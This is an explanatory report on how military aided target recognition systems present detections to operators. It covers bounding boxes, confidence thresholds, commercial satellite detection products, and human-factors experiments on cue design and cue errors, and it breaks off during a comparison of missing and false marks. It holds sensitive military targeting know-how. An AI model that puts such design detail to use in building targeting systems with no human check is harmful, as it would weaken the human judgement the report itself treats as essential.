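# Operator displays for military target detection: bounding boxes, class labels and confidence scores

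## What does a target detector show its operator, and how are the marks produced?

Aided target recognition is software that marks or classifies possible targets in sensor imagery for a person who makes the decision. The imagery can come from a tank's thermal sight, a drone's camera or a radar satellite. The operator's screen usually shows a bounding box, which is a rectangle around an object, with a class label such as "truck" and a confidence score from 0 to 1 next to it. The detector is the model that produces all three. Armies pursued the technology during the Cold War, when they feared having to pick out massed combat vehicles coming through the Fulda Gap in Germany. Detectors of this kind are now used in programmes such as the US military's Project Maven.

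Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, distinguishes aided from automatic recognition by whether a human makes the final decision. In aided recognition, an observer looks at the annotations and decides whether they are correct and what to do about them. Automatic recognition, as in a missile's seeker, leaves out this human check. The military wanted the aid mainly to save time. When Ratches wrote, people were much better than algorithms at telling targets from background, but too slow to search everything the sensors delivered. His comparison of ability predates today's neural-network detectors and may no longer hold, but operator displays still assume that a human makes the final decision.

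The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a target as any object of military interest, which includes a parked lorry or a tunnel as well as a tank.

### From image to candidate boxes

The system first removes noise from the sensor's image, stabilises it and corrects dead pixels. At this point the recognition software and the operator may already be receiving different versions of the image. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software receives 14-bit images (16,384 brightness levels) at 120 frames per second, while the operator watches 8-bit video (256 levels) at 30. A box can therefore mark something that is barely visible on the operator's screen.

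The detector then proposes places where an object might be. Older military designs used a "prescreener" to pick out anomalies and a classifier to sort them. Two-stage neural networks similarly find candidate regions first and then classify them, while one-stage networks predict boxes and classes together across the whole image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one-stage detector that was built for general civilian use but serves well enough as an example.

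For each image, the dense version of this detector produces 8,400 candidates, one for each position in three grids (80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20) laid over a picture of 640 × 640 pixels. Each candidate consists of four numbers that define a box and one raw score for each class. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts each raw score x to a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.50 and 2 becomes 0.88. Normally, the class with the highest score becomes the label, and that score becomes the confidence score.

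The detector computes each class score with a separate sigmoid, so the scores for one candidate box need not add up to 1. A box might score 0.62 for "truck" and 0.55 for "bus", but the screen would show only "truck 0.62". A score of 0.62 also does not guarantee that 62 of 100 such boxes contain trucks. Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the observed share of correct detections.

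Detectors are known to be weak on small objects. Jocher and colleagues explain that the usual training method can fail to assign any candidate to an object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid, and the network then learns nothing from that example. Their design adds a rule that guarantees such objects a candidate. This matters for military imagery because a vehicle at long range may cover only a few pixels.

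### Removing duplicates by overlap

A detector typically produces several candidate boxes for one truck, each slightly offset from the others. Most detectors use non-maximum suppression to reduce them to one. According to *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the same detector, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring box and removes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. The software then repeats this with the remaining boxes.

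The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the second is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the first, they share 30 × 20 = 600 square pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so their intersection over union is 0.6. With a suppression limit of 0.5, the lower-scoring box is removed.

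That is the right outcome if both boxes belong to one truck, but if they belong to two, one partly hidden behind the other, the rule deletes a real vehicle's box and the operator sees only one. Overlapping boxes are also a problem in overhead imagery. An upright rectangle around a lorry 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked at 45 degrees, covers about 55 square metres, although the lorry covers only 20, and it overlaps the boxes of neighbouring vehicles. Jocher and colleagues give such excessive overlap as a reason for using rotated boxes, which their detector also offers.

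Their default setting does not use suppression. During training, a second output branch learns to give one prediction per object, and in use it returns at most 300 detections per image. The older method, which uses suppression, is typically still slightly more accurate but takes more processing.

### The confidence threshold

Many of the surviving boxes have low scores. The software hides detections that score below a confidence threshold, which somebody has to choose. At a given threshold, precision is the share of shown detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that are shown.

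Suppose that a scene contains 10 vehicles and that the same detector runs at two settings:

| Threshold | True boxes | False boxes | Vehicles without a box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes six boxes, three of them on real vehicles. At 0.5 the operator has twelve boxes to check, four of which are wrong, and two vehicles to find unaided. At 0.8 there are fewer boxes and each is more likely to be correct, but half the vehicles are unmarked. The detector is the same in both rows, and the threshold changes only which of its errors the operator has to deal with. A false box is easier to catch than a missing one because it is on the screen for the operator to inspect.

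Which setting is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Ratches reports that false alarms in ground combat can be so frequent that the operator switches the aid off, and points out that a crew that fires at a false target gives away its own position. An example from automated driving shows the opposite error, a missed object. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) ran a detector at a threshold of 0.55, which had given the best planned routes in their tests. In one scene, the detector found a bus near the car but scored it below 0.55, so the bus was not passed to the route planner. They then kept every nearby or fast-approaching object whatever its score. This restored the bus but also let through many false detections, which made the planned routes slightly worse on average across ten driving sequences.

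A second detector in the same study did best at a threshold of 0.15 or 0.25, depending on whether the study used the mean or the median result. A score of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning across detectors, and a threshold tuned for one detector can't be used to choose the threshold for another.

Engineers often sweep the threshold from high to low and plot the detection rate against false alarms, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that the curve describes only one test set, and that a threshold chosen from it is not guaranteed to perform the same on new data. The figures also depend on what the testers accept as a correct box. Under one rule, the reported point must lie within a set distance of the true one. Under another, the reported and true regions must share enough pixels; civilian benchmarks commonly require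 an intersection over union of at least 0.5. A box that covers only the front third of a truck can pass under one rule and fail under another. A failed box usually counts twice, as a false alarm and as a missed truck.

### What reaches the screen

Capella Space, which operates radar satellites, sells an aircraft detector whose output format shows how much happens between the model's output and what the user sees.

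| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Class name | For example "Military Fighter" |
| Aircraft size | I to VI, from the area of the bounding box |
| Length and wingspan | In metres |
| Orientation | 0 to 180 degrees from north; does not show which way the nose points |
| Final confidence | 0 to 1, adjusted for object size and distribution |
| Original confidence (diagnostic version only) | 0 to 1, as the model produced it |
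| True-positive probability (diagnostic version only) | 0 to 1, the probability that the detection is true |
| Probable airfield (diagnostic version only) | Whether the detection lies inside a mapped airfield |

Each aircraft thus has three numbers between 0 and 1, and the ordinary user receives only one of them, which is not the one the model produced. According to the company's description of its output files, the main product keeps only detections that score 0.5 or higher and fall within a known airport boundary. This removes many false detections for someone counting aircraft at airfields. However, a fighter dispersed to a stretch of motorway would appear only in the diagnostic version, however high its score.

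Satellogic's *Analytics*, the documentation of a satellite-image product first released in May 2026, describes three labels for each object: a broad category, a parent class and a fine class that can be as specific as "mig-29". The confidence score is optional and does not yet exist for all classes. The company reports detection precision of 92.0% and recall of 57.0% for aircraft, 64.1% and 79.7% for vessels, and 56.3% and 53.1% for land equipment. For land equipment, this means that about 44 of every 100 boxes are wrong and 47 of every 100 objects have no box. Satellogic does not publish the threshold for these figures, or show buyers how precision and recall would change at other thresholds. The known faults it lists include merging tightly parked trucks under one box, splitting a large ship into several, and marking sun glint as a vessel.

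The meaning of "confidence" also varies between products. Planet's *Technical Specification* for aircraft detection has a single label, "aircraft", and a score for the detection, which is 0.805 in the sample record. It states a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78 for aircraft of at least 20 metres. Planet's *Technical Specification* for vessel detection has a field for confidence in the assigned label. If a display shows only a number beside a box, the operator can't tell whether it is the confidence that an object is present or the confidence that the object is, for example, a tanker.

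For live video, the marks can be sent as metadata within the stream. The open-source stanag4609 tutorial *Add AI detections as VMTI* runs a small detector on footage of road traffic, writes the detections in the metadata format that military video systems use for moving targets, and has a player draw them as green boxes. Each record holds an identity number, the box in pixels, a confidence score and a label, and the demonstration uses a threshold of 0.35. The format can carry more information than most screens show. ImpleoTV's field list, *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, has separate entries for the total number of targets detected in a frame and the number reported. A display that used both could show the operator that the detector found fourteen objects and that nine are on the screen.

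### Detection, recognition, identification, and the decision to attack

Military terms describe different levels of knowledge about an object. In the version Leachtenauer tabulated in a 2003 conference paper, detection means knowing that the object is a military vehicle, recognition means knowing its type (tank, armoured personnel carrier, truck), and identification means knowing the model. Ratches puts classification, such as telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, below recognition, and adds a further level, "fingerprinting", for singling out one particular vehicle, such as the car used to plant a bomb.

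Recognising a target takes a sharper image than detecting it, and identifying it takes a sharper one still. A NATO standard for image intensifiers assumes that a target 2.3 metres across must span 1 line pair (a dark bar and a light one) for a 50% chance of detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. A line pair takes at least two pixels, so identification needs about 12 pixels across the target, or one for every 19 centimetres. These rules describe human observers and do not transfer directly to neural networks, but they give a sense of scale. In Planet's imagery, which has a resolution of 3.7 metres, a 20-metre aircraft is between five and six pixels long, and the detector labels it only as "aircraft".

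The terms are not fully settled. Self, Miller and Dixon, in a report for the US Army's night-vision directorate, revised the definitions of all four levels from detection to identification. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a programme in which a person on foot counted as "identified" once the system established that he was carrying a large weapon and not a piece of lumber. Computer scientists add to the confusion by calling any labelled box a detection, even though the label "Military Fighter" is roughly a recognition and "mig-29" an identification.

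None of these levels settles whether anyone may attack the object. A correctly identified T-72 tank may belong to the enemy or to a NATO army. Ratches treats judging a person's intent as a separate task, outside the hierarchy and among the hardest. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against that advantage, and a commander may have orders that are stricter than the law. The label "Truck 0.91" helps answer only whether the object contributes to military action. People with other information have to answer the remaining questions, and a display that prints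 "target" over the box obscures the difference between an object that has been detected and one that may be attacked.

### How experiments measure the operator

Precision and recall measure how well the boxes match the targets. To measure how the boxes affect an observer's judgments, experimenters usually show the observer images with and without targets and record the answers. The hit rate H is the share of target images to which the observer answers "target", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of target-free images that get the same answer. Either rate alone is easy to improve, since an observer who always answers "target" has a perfect H.

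Signal detection theory separates ability from willingness. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer tells targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, measures how readily the observer says "target":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) = 0.84. A d′ of zero means the observer is guessing. A c of zero means no bias, and a negative c means a bias toward saying "target". The formulas assume that the observer's impressions of targets and non-targets follow two normal curves of equal width.

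Suppose that operators reach H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 without boxes, and H = 0.90 and F = 0.35 with them. Without boxes, d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. With boxes, d′ = 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67 and c = −0.45. The operators tell targets from non-targets no better with boxes than without, but they are more willing to say "target". A report that gave only the ten-point rise in hits would therefore make the boxes look more useful than they are. The change may still be worth having where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but simply telling operators to report anything doubtful could achieve the same.

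F also differs from the false boxes in the earlier table because calculating it requires a count of the occasions on which a false alarm could have happened. An experimenter with 100 empty images has that count, but a detector scanning open country does not, so developers often count false alarms per square kilometre or per square degree of view. An operator's H and F alone are also not enough to predict how often "target" will be right in the field, because that depends on how rare targets are. With 100 target images and 100 empty ones, the operator with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.20 is right in 80 of 100 "target" answers. With 10 target images among 1,000, the same rates yield 8 hits and 198 false alarms, so about 4% of the "target" answers are right. Targets are much rarer in most surveillance work than in experiments that put one in half of their images.

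Response time is the other common measure. Ratches considers the time saved to be the aid's real benefit, and cites tests in which operators with the software acquired targets about ten times as fast as operators alone. To measure workload as operators felt it, many studies use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire completed after the task. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the full version they also compare the six items in pairs, fifteen comparisons in all, and the number of times they choose an item becomes its weight in the average. Many experimenters leave the weights out, so scores from two studies are not always comparable. Neither response time nor workload means much without the hits and false alarms, because an operator who accepts every box unchecked may well be fast and report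 little effort while passing on all the detector's false boxes.

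## Does making a target stand out from its background help the operator?

A mark saves time when the operator would otherwise have to search for the target. It can also draw attention away from targets that the detector missed, and there is some evidence that more conspicuous marks make this worse. Whether marking helps overall depends partly on how hard the search would be without it.

### Why clutter and poor contrast slow the search

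Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model in which people inspect objects one at a time until they find the right one:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects in the scene, T is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a cue that was always right cut the time needed to find an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5. The group calculated from this that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds. With those values, 30 more similar objects would add about 5 seconds to an unaided search. A perfect cue removes nearly all the searching but leaves the 4.6 seconds, because the operator still has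 to check that the object is the right one.

Clutter slows the search by raising n. Low contrast and camouflage raise T, because each object needs a longer look, and they can also raise n. An operator looking for a tank in a clear image can dismiss bushes without looking directly at them. If the image is poor or the tank is painted like a bush, the operator has to look directly at some of them. The model is only approximate, since operators can notice a bright or oddly coloured target at once.

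*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) measured these effects without any marks on the screen. The target was a Scud missile launcher, which can reach a safe site within three to five minutes of firing. Ten operators, most of them military aircrew, each judged 312 simulated radar images five times. An image could contain the launcher, a cargo truck, both or neither, among 15, 45 or 135 trees.

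| Condition | Sensitivity (d′) | Time to find the launcher | Time to answer correctly that there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trees | 3.5 | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
| 45 trees | 3.4 | 3.1 s | 3.9 s |
| 135 trees | 3.4 | 3.4 s | 4.9 s |
| Vehicle head-on | 3.2 | 3.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Vehicle broadside | 3.5 | 2.7 s | 3.8 s |
| Vehicle tail-on | 3.2 | 3.6 s | 4.2 s |

With 135 trees instead of 15, operators took 0.4 seconds longer to find the launcher and 1.4 seconds longer to decide that it was absent. That fits the model, since operators can stop once they find the launcher but have to search all of a scene without it. Their confidence also fell in the most cluttered scenes. The loss of sensitivity was small, though, and the task was fairly easy, with operators finding the launcher about 93% of the time. Adding up to three trucks did not reduce accuracy, probably because the trucks were 6 metres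 long and the launcher 13.

Orientation affected sensitivity more than clutter did. From the front or back, the difference in length and the distinctive radar return from the truck's machine gun were both hard to see. See and colleagues cite an older experiment with ship models in which the effect was much larger. At a simulated range of 26 kilometres, observers could tell merchant ships from warships about 80% of the time when the ship was broadside, but only about 10% when it was nearly bow-on. A box would have helped these observers only to find the ship, because it can't restore features that the sensor did not capture.

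### Boxes, glows, dimming and arrows

Hard highlighting marks an object with something sharp and conspicuous, such as a box or a solid outline. A box needs only the four numbers that a detector already produces. An outline follows the object's shape, so the software must also work out which pixels belong to the object. Both add lines to the picture, which overlap and become clutter in a crowded scene.

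Soft highlighting uses a graded glow, tint or change of brightness. The software can also fade everything the detector rates as unlikely to be a target. This makes the remaining objects stand out without drawing anything over them, but it also fades any target the detector missed. An arrow is useful when the target is outside the operator's view, as often happens with a head-mounted display.

Army researchers became interested in soft highlighting because of augmented reality, in which a headset or vehicle display draws marks over the operator's view of the real scene. In 2019, Larkin and colleagues proposed using soft highlights in these displays so that the marks would distract soldiers less.

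### What conspicuous marks can hide

Boxes and arrows may cause attentional tunnelling, in which the operator attends to marked items at the expense of unmarked ones. Military researchers cite Yeh and Wickens (2001), among other works, for the finding that salient cues can draw attention away from unexpected targets. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers looked for hostile targets using a cue that was right 85% of the time. The cue appeared either on a hand-held screen or as an arrow in a head-mounted display. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right and did more harm when it pointed at a non-target. It also made the soldiers less likely to notice more important threats that had no cue.

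Several medical studies reviewed by Kneusel and Mozer (2016) in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* test the effect on attention more cleanly. In one, Krupinski and colleagues showed radiology residents chest X-rays with a circle around one region. The region contained a tumour in half the images, so the circle gave no clue to whether one was there. It still made residents better at judging that region and worse at finding tumours elsewhere. Drew and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked for a letter T among Ls in cloudy noise, and found that marks narrowed the area people searched.

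Timing also seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues found that radiologists missed more of the unmarked abnormalities when the marks were there from the start, but that the marks had little effect when they appeared after the radiologist had read the image. A military display could likewise show the boxes only after the operator has looked at the image, but that would give up some of the time the boxes are supposed to save. The delay is more practical for an analyst with a stored satellite image than for a tank crew.

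The experiment that Warden and colleagues ran themselves shows how a cue's strength and its danger can go together. They gave 56 psychology students a see-through headset and had them find one object among 48 in a room. All the objects were built from coloured toy blocks and looked rather alike. Students studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched with one of three cues or with none:

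- an arrow that kept pointing at the target as the head turned
- a small overhead map of the room with a box around the target
- an icon that kept the target's picture in view but did not show where the target was

Students searched fastest with the arrow and next fastest with the map. They were slower with the icon than with no cue, partly because they could keep comparing each object with the picture. All three cues improved accuracy on average.

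For half the students, the cues were wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials the real target was missing and the cue led to a look-alike, so students should have reported the target absent. With the arrow, accuracy was 89% when the cue was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the icon, it was 80% and 43%. The map produced almost the same pattern as the arrow. Students who knew where to look apparently checked the object there less carefully, even though the instructions had warned them that the cues could fail.

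These numbers allow a rough calculation of when the arrow is worth having. If the cue is right with probability r, the expected accuracy is:

arrow: 0.89r + 0.13(1 − r)

icon: 0.80r + 0.43(1 − r)

At the experiment's r of 0.83, the calculated accuracy is 76% with the arrow and 74% with the icon, and the arrow is also much faster. The two are equally accurate at an r of about 0.77. Below about 0.68, the arrow would do worse than no cue, since unaided students were right about 65% of the time. Satellogic's stated precision is above both 0.77 and 0.68 for aircraft and below both for land equipment.

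The limits shouldn't be carried over directly to satellite images or tank sights. The calculation assumes that people trust the arrow just as much when it fails more often, but they usually trust it less. Each student also saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the 13% and 43% come from about 56 trials each. The gap between them is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact break-even points are uncertain.

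### Soft highlighting in still images

Kneusel and Mozer argue that soft highlights can guide attention without the drawbacks of boxes. They ran seven experiments with paid online workers. In three of these, participants looked for a McDonald's restaurant in a greyscale satellite photograph of a town. The search resembles an analyst's because the target is small, varies in layout and sits among many similar roofs and car parks, although the participants were not trained analysts.

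A neural network scored every part of each image. In the hard condition, the software drew a red box wherever the score reached 0.5. In the soft condition, it tinted each part red in proportion to its score, so likely places were strongly coloured and unlikely ones stayed grey. The software drew between 2 and 15 boxes per image, with a median of six, but no image held more than one restaurant, so most boxes were false.

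In the first satellite experiment, 84 people clicked until they found the restaurant, and each person worked with two of the three displays. Those who worked with the soft highlight and no marks took an average of 5.4 seconds with the highlight and 9.7 seconds without it. Those who worked with the soft highlight and boxes took an average of 5.2 seconds with the highlight and 7.4 seconds with boxes. People also clicked on fewer wrong places with the soft highlight (3.6 per image) than with boxes (6.1) or no marks (7.6).

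Every image in that experiment contained a restaurant, so nobody could miss one by giving up. The next two experiments, with 90 people each, left the restaurant out of a third of the images and let people answer that there was none. In the first of these, a buzzer sounded after each wrong click and the person could try again. In the second, people could give only one answer.

| Measure | No mark | Boxes | Soft highlight |
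|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer for wrong clicks | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Time on images without a restaurant, with the buzzer | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found, one answer only | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d′), one answer only | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

Boxes helped a lot, even though most of them were false. Both kinds of highlight also led people to report more restaurants in images that had none, but sensitivity rose as well, so people were not just more willing to say "restaurant". With either highlight, people did better than the network alone, whose d′ Kneusel and Mozer calculated as about 2.0 to 2.2.

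The advantage of soft highlights over boxes is less certain. When the researchers calculated sensitivity for each person separately, it averaged 2.60 with soft highlights and 2.45 with boxes, a difference just short of statistical significance. People also took nearly two seconds longer with soft highlights on images without a restaurant. That delay could add up in surveillance, where most images contain no target.

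Soft highlighting may also have done better because it gave people more information. The tint showed the network's confidence, while the boxes showed only which places had passed the threshold, so a restaurant that scored 0.4 had a faint tint in one display and no box in the other. The experiments can't separate the effect of this extra information from that of the softer appearance.

Kneusel and Mozer also checked for attentional tunnelling by measuring how often people found restaurants that scored below 0.5 and so had no box. People found these about as often with boxes elsewhere in the image as with no marks. This differs from the medical findings, possibly because people who saw six boxes for one restaurant soon learned not to rely on them. But only about a quarter of the restaurants scored that low, so a small drop in detection could have gone unnoticed.

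In their earlier experiments, people looked for the digit 2 in a grid of 100 handwritten digits, and the software faded digits that were unlikely to be 2s into a light background. With simulated classifiers that were only slightly better than chance, people found the targets faster when the amount of fading varied with the classifier's score than when each digit was either dark or pale. The effects were small to medium. Random fading seemed to make people slightly worse than no fading, which is a reason not to use a detector to fade scenes in which it performs badly.

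### Soldiers in a moving scene

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), Gardony and colleagues tested both styles in a task closer to combat. They put 41 male active-duty US soldiers in a virtual-reality headset and analysed data from 40. Each soldier guarded an entry point while an armed figure in camouflage walked towards him. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly or enemy, and press one button to let it pass or another to shoot. He also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four nearby windows.

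The researchers made the decision harder by blending the friendly and enemy patterns. Some figures wore a pure pattern, and others wore a 65% or 51% mixture. Every participant did 24 trials with yellow bounding boxes, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no marks, in varying order. The marks showed where the figure was but not which side it was on. About ten other civilians were in view at any time, and each had a one-in-three chance of being marked by mistake.

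| Measure | No mark | Box | Soft highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the figure at the decision | 27.7 m | 25 m | 27.3 m |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 36.2 | 38.3 | 45 |

Neither mark made soldiers look at the approaching figure sooner or reduced friend-or-foe errors. The camouflage had a much larger effect on errors. Soldiers misjudged 6.6% of the pure patterns, 12.2% of the 65% mixtures and 50% of the 51% mixtures, which is no better than guessing. With boxes, soldiers let the figure come 2 to 3 metres closer before deciding. The difference is statistically reliable, but Gardony and colleagues call it slight, and the extra time did not make the decisions more accurate.

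Soldiers were clearly more frustrated with the soft highlight than with no marks, while their frustration with boxes did not differ reliably from either. With the highlight, they also spent more of their time looking at roads, buildings and sky, and several reported eye discomfort. Those who were more frustrated with the highlight made more friend-or-foe errors, although the correlation was modest (0.36) and does not show which caused the other.

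This experiment left hardly any search for marks to shorten, so it doesn't show that marks fail to help soldiers find targets. The approaching figure appeared in one of only four places and then walked down a central corridor that the civilians kept out of. Soldiers usually looked at it within a second even without a mark, so n in the search model was already close to zero.

The false marks weakened the aid further. Three or four civilians were wrongly marked at a time, so only a fifth to a quarter of the marks in view were on the right person. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers may have learned to ignore the marks. There was also little reason to expect fewer friend-or-foe errors, since the marks gave no information about the camouflage and didn't give soldiers more time to study it.

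The experiment was also a weak test of attentional tunnelling. Soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, with no overall difference between the three displays. But a civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of the same four windows, and moved about to attract attention, so soldiers could routinely check the windows. The experiment did not test the dangerous case, which is a rare threat in a place that nobody is watching.

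One result counts against the idea that a softer mark leaves more attention for the surroundings. Half the time, the civilian appeared only once the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. With the soft highlight, soldiers reported 81% of these civilians, compared with 90% of those who appeared on a timer. The other two displays showed no reliable gap. The evidence is statistically borderline and comes from one comparison among many, so the result should be tested again before it is used to guide design.

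The complaints about the glow may come from how the researchers drew it. To imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, they gave it a grainy pattern, which probably flickered as the figure moved, and they changed its width at random every quarter of a second. A smooth, steady glow might not cause the same discomfort. However, a real detector's output also shifts from frame to frame, so designers would have to account for this in any soft highlight on live video.

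The two studies tested different kinds of soft highlight. Kneusel and Mozer used a tint, graded by confidence, to help people find hard-to-see targets in still images. The soldiers saw a flickering glow, with no confidence information, around a person who was easy to find. The satellite experiments are therefore the better guide for analysts searching still images, although the participants were novices looking for restaurants. For a headset or live video, there is so far little reason to replace a steady box with a glow. Gardony and colleagues suggest keeping the box and showing any uncertainty as a separate feature beside it.

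## What happens when boxes are misplaced, missing or false?

A detector can put a box in the wrong place, leave a target without one, or draw one around something that is not a target. In experiments, misplaced boxes have mostly slowed people down. Missing boxes leave people to search unaided, which they can often do. False boxes are worse because they can make people less accurate than they would be with no boxes. The harm seems to depend on how easily people can check the boxes.

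### Boxes in the wrong place

*Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) reports an experiment on how much the exact position of a box matters. Online workers counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 workers in each of seven conditions. The researchers altered accurate boxes instead of using a real detector.

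To misplace a box, they shifted it in a random direction until its intersection over union with the accurate box was 0.5. A sideways shift would be a third of the box's width, since (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5. They also tried replacing each box with a small red dot at its centre.

| Marks on the image | Mean counting error | Time per image | Trust in the system (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 s | – |
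| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Accurate centre dots | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |
| Shifted centre dots | 1.5 | 18.5 s | 63.7 |
| Accurate boxes plus as many false ones | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Accurate boxes with half removed | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |

Shifting the boxes did not make the counts worse; the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 is not statistically significant. But workers took almost 13 seconds longer per image, probably because they had to count more carefully when the boxes didn't line up with the animals. The delay should be confirmed in another experiment, since the times with shifted boxes varied oddly little compared with the other conditions.

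Centre dots halved the error. Where boxes overlap, their lines form new rectangles, which de Witte and colleagues suggest people may count as extra boxes. Dots avoid this problem. A shift also matters less with dots, because when a box moves by a third of its width, its centre still lies within the accurate box. On a military display, dots would reduce the clutter over a convoy. However, they don't show an object's size, and the dots in this study were 9 pixels across, large enough to hide a distant vehicle completely.

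A counting task can show whether people correct a detector's mistakes. In an image of 12 creatures with 12 false boxes added, a worker who counted boxes would be wrong by 12. The average error of 2.5 suggests that most workers checked what was in the boxes. The task can't show whether they would have picked out the right object, because a shifted box still adds one to the count, and a missed fish in one corner cancels a rock counted in another. An operator who has to choose one vehicle in a row needs to know which vehicle the box belongs to. The photographs were also clear and the animals fairly large, so a false box was easy to spot.

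### Cues that point a few degrees off

Two US Army experiments tested misplaced cues in a task closer to targeting. *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) tested 18 soldiers, and *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 29. Soldiers steered a simulated thermal sensor with hand grips to look for one person with a rifle among unarmed people standing in a 60-degree arc. A symbol above the armed person, repeated on a direction ring, showed the soldiers where to look. On some trials, the researchers moved the symbol between 1 and 5 degrees to one side.

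Errors of this size usually come from the display, not the detector. If the software draws a box on the same image that it analysed, the box can only be off by as much as the detector got wrong. If it transfers the mark to a headset or another sensor, any misalignment between the two adds to the error. The resulting distance on the ground is:

displacement = range × tan(angular error)

Judging by the number of people in view, the ranges in the 2024 experiment were about 150, 500 and 1,000 metres. At 1,000 metres, a 1-degree error places the symbol about 17 metres from the target, and a 5-degree error places it about 87 metres away. In the densest scenes, people stood half a metre apart, so even the 1-degree error put about 35 people between the symbol and the target. By comparison, a box shifted by a third of its width on a 6-metre truck is off by 2 metres, or about 0.1 degrees at 1,000 metres.

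The 2024 results at the longest range were as follows.

| Cue | Time saved compared with no cue | Correct within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the target | 21.2 s | 99.3% |
| 1 degree off | 18.1 s | 98.6% |
| 3 degrees off | 13.4 s | 94.9% |
| 5 degrees off | 12.9 s | 94.5% |
| None | – | 70.6% |

Even the worst cue was much better than none, because soldiers had to search only a few degrees on either side of it instead of the whole 60-degree arc. Cues helped most in the hardest searches. In the densest scenes at the longest range, soldiers without a cue succeeded in only 39% of trials. In an earlier pilot with a narrower arc, soldiers at long range did little better with a cue that was 4 degrees off than with no cue. In both later experiments, cue errors made no meaningful difference at the closest range.

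The sensor's zoom probably explains why the delay grew so much between 1 and 3 degrees. Soldiers needed the zoom to see the target at the longest range, and the zoomed view was 2.7 degrees wide. When they centred it on the symbol, the target was in view if the symbol was 1 degree off but not if it was 3 degrees off. The 2019 experiment showed a similar pattern, with a delay of 1.0 seconds at 1 degree, which could be due to chance, and 8.4 seconds at 4 degrees.

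Most failures in both experiments came from running out of time. The 2024 experiment accepted any answer within 1.35 degrees of the target (about 24 metres at the longest range), so some wrong choices could have counted as correct. The 2019 experiment accepted only answers within half a metre, and more than 99% of the answers soldiers gave in time were still correct. The misplaced cues therefore slowed soldiers down but rarely led them to choose the wrong person.

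That may be because nobody else in the scene held anything that looked like a weapon. A symbol that drifts from an armed man to one carrying a shovel could be as misleading as the wrong arrows in Warden and colleagues' experiment, but neither Army experiment tested this.

### Missing marks compared with false marks

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared missing markers with false ones. The 140 participants (83 students and 57 online workers) clicked on every tank they could find in simulated grassland scenes, helped by an aid that placed an icon above tanks. For one group, the aid's only error was to leave some tanks unmarked. For the other group, it marked every tank but also marked some houses.

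The aid's reliability varied from 25% to 100% in six steps, and participants also searched nine scenes without it. At 40% reliability, the aid had a recall of 0.40 and perfect precision for the group with missing marks, and a precision of 0.40 and perfect recall for the group with false marks.

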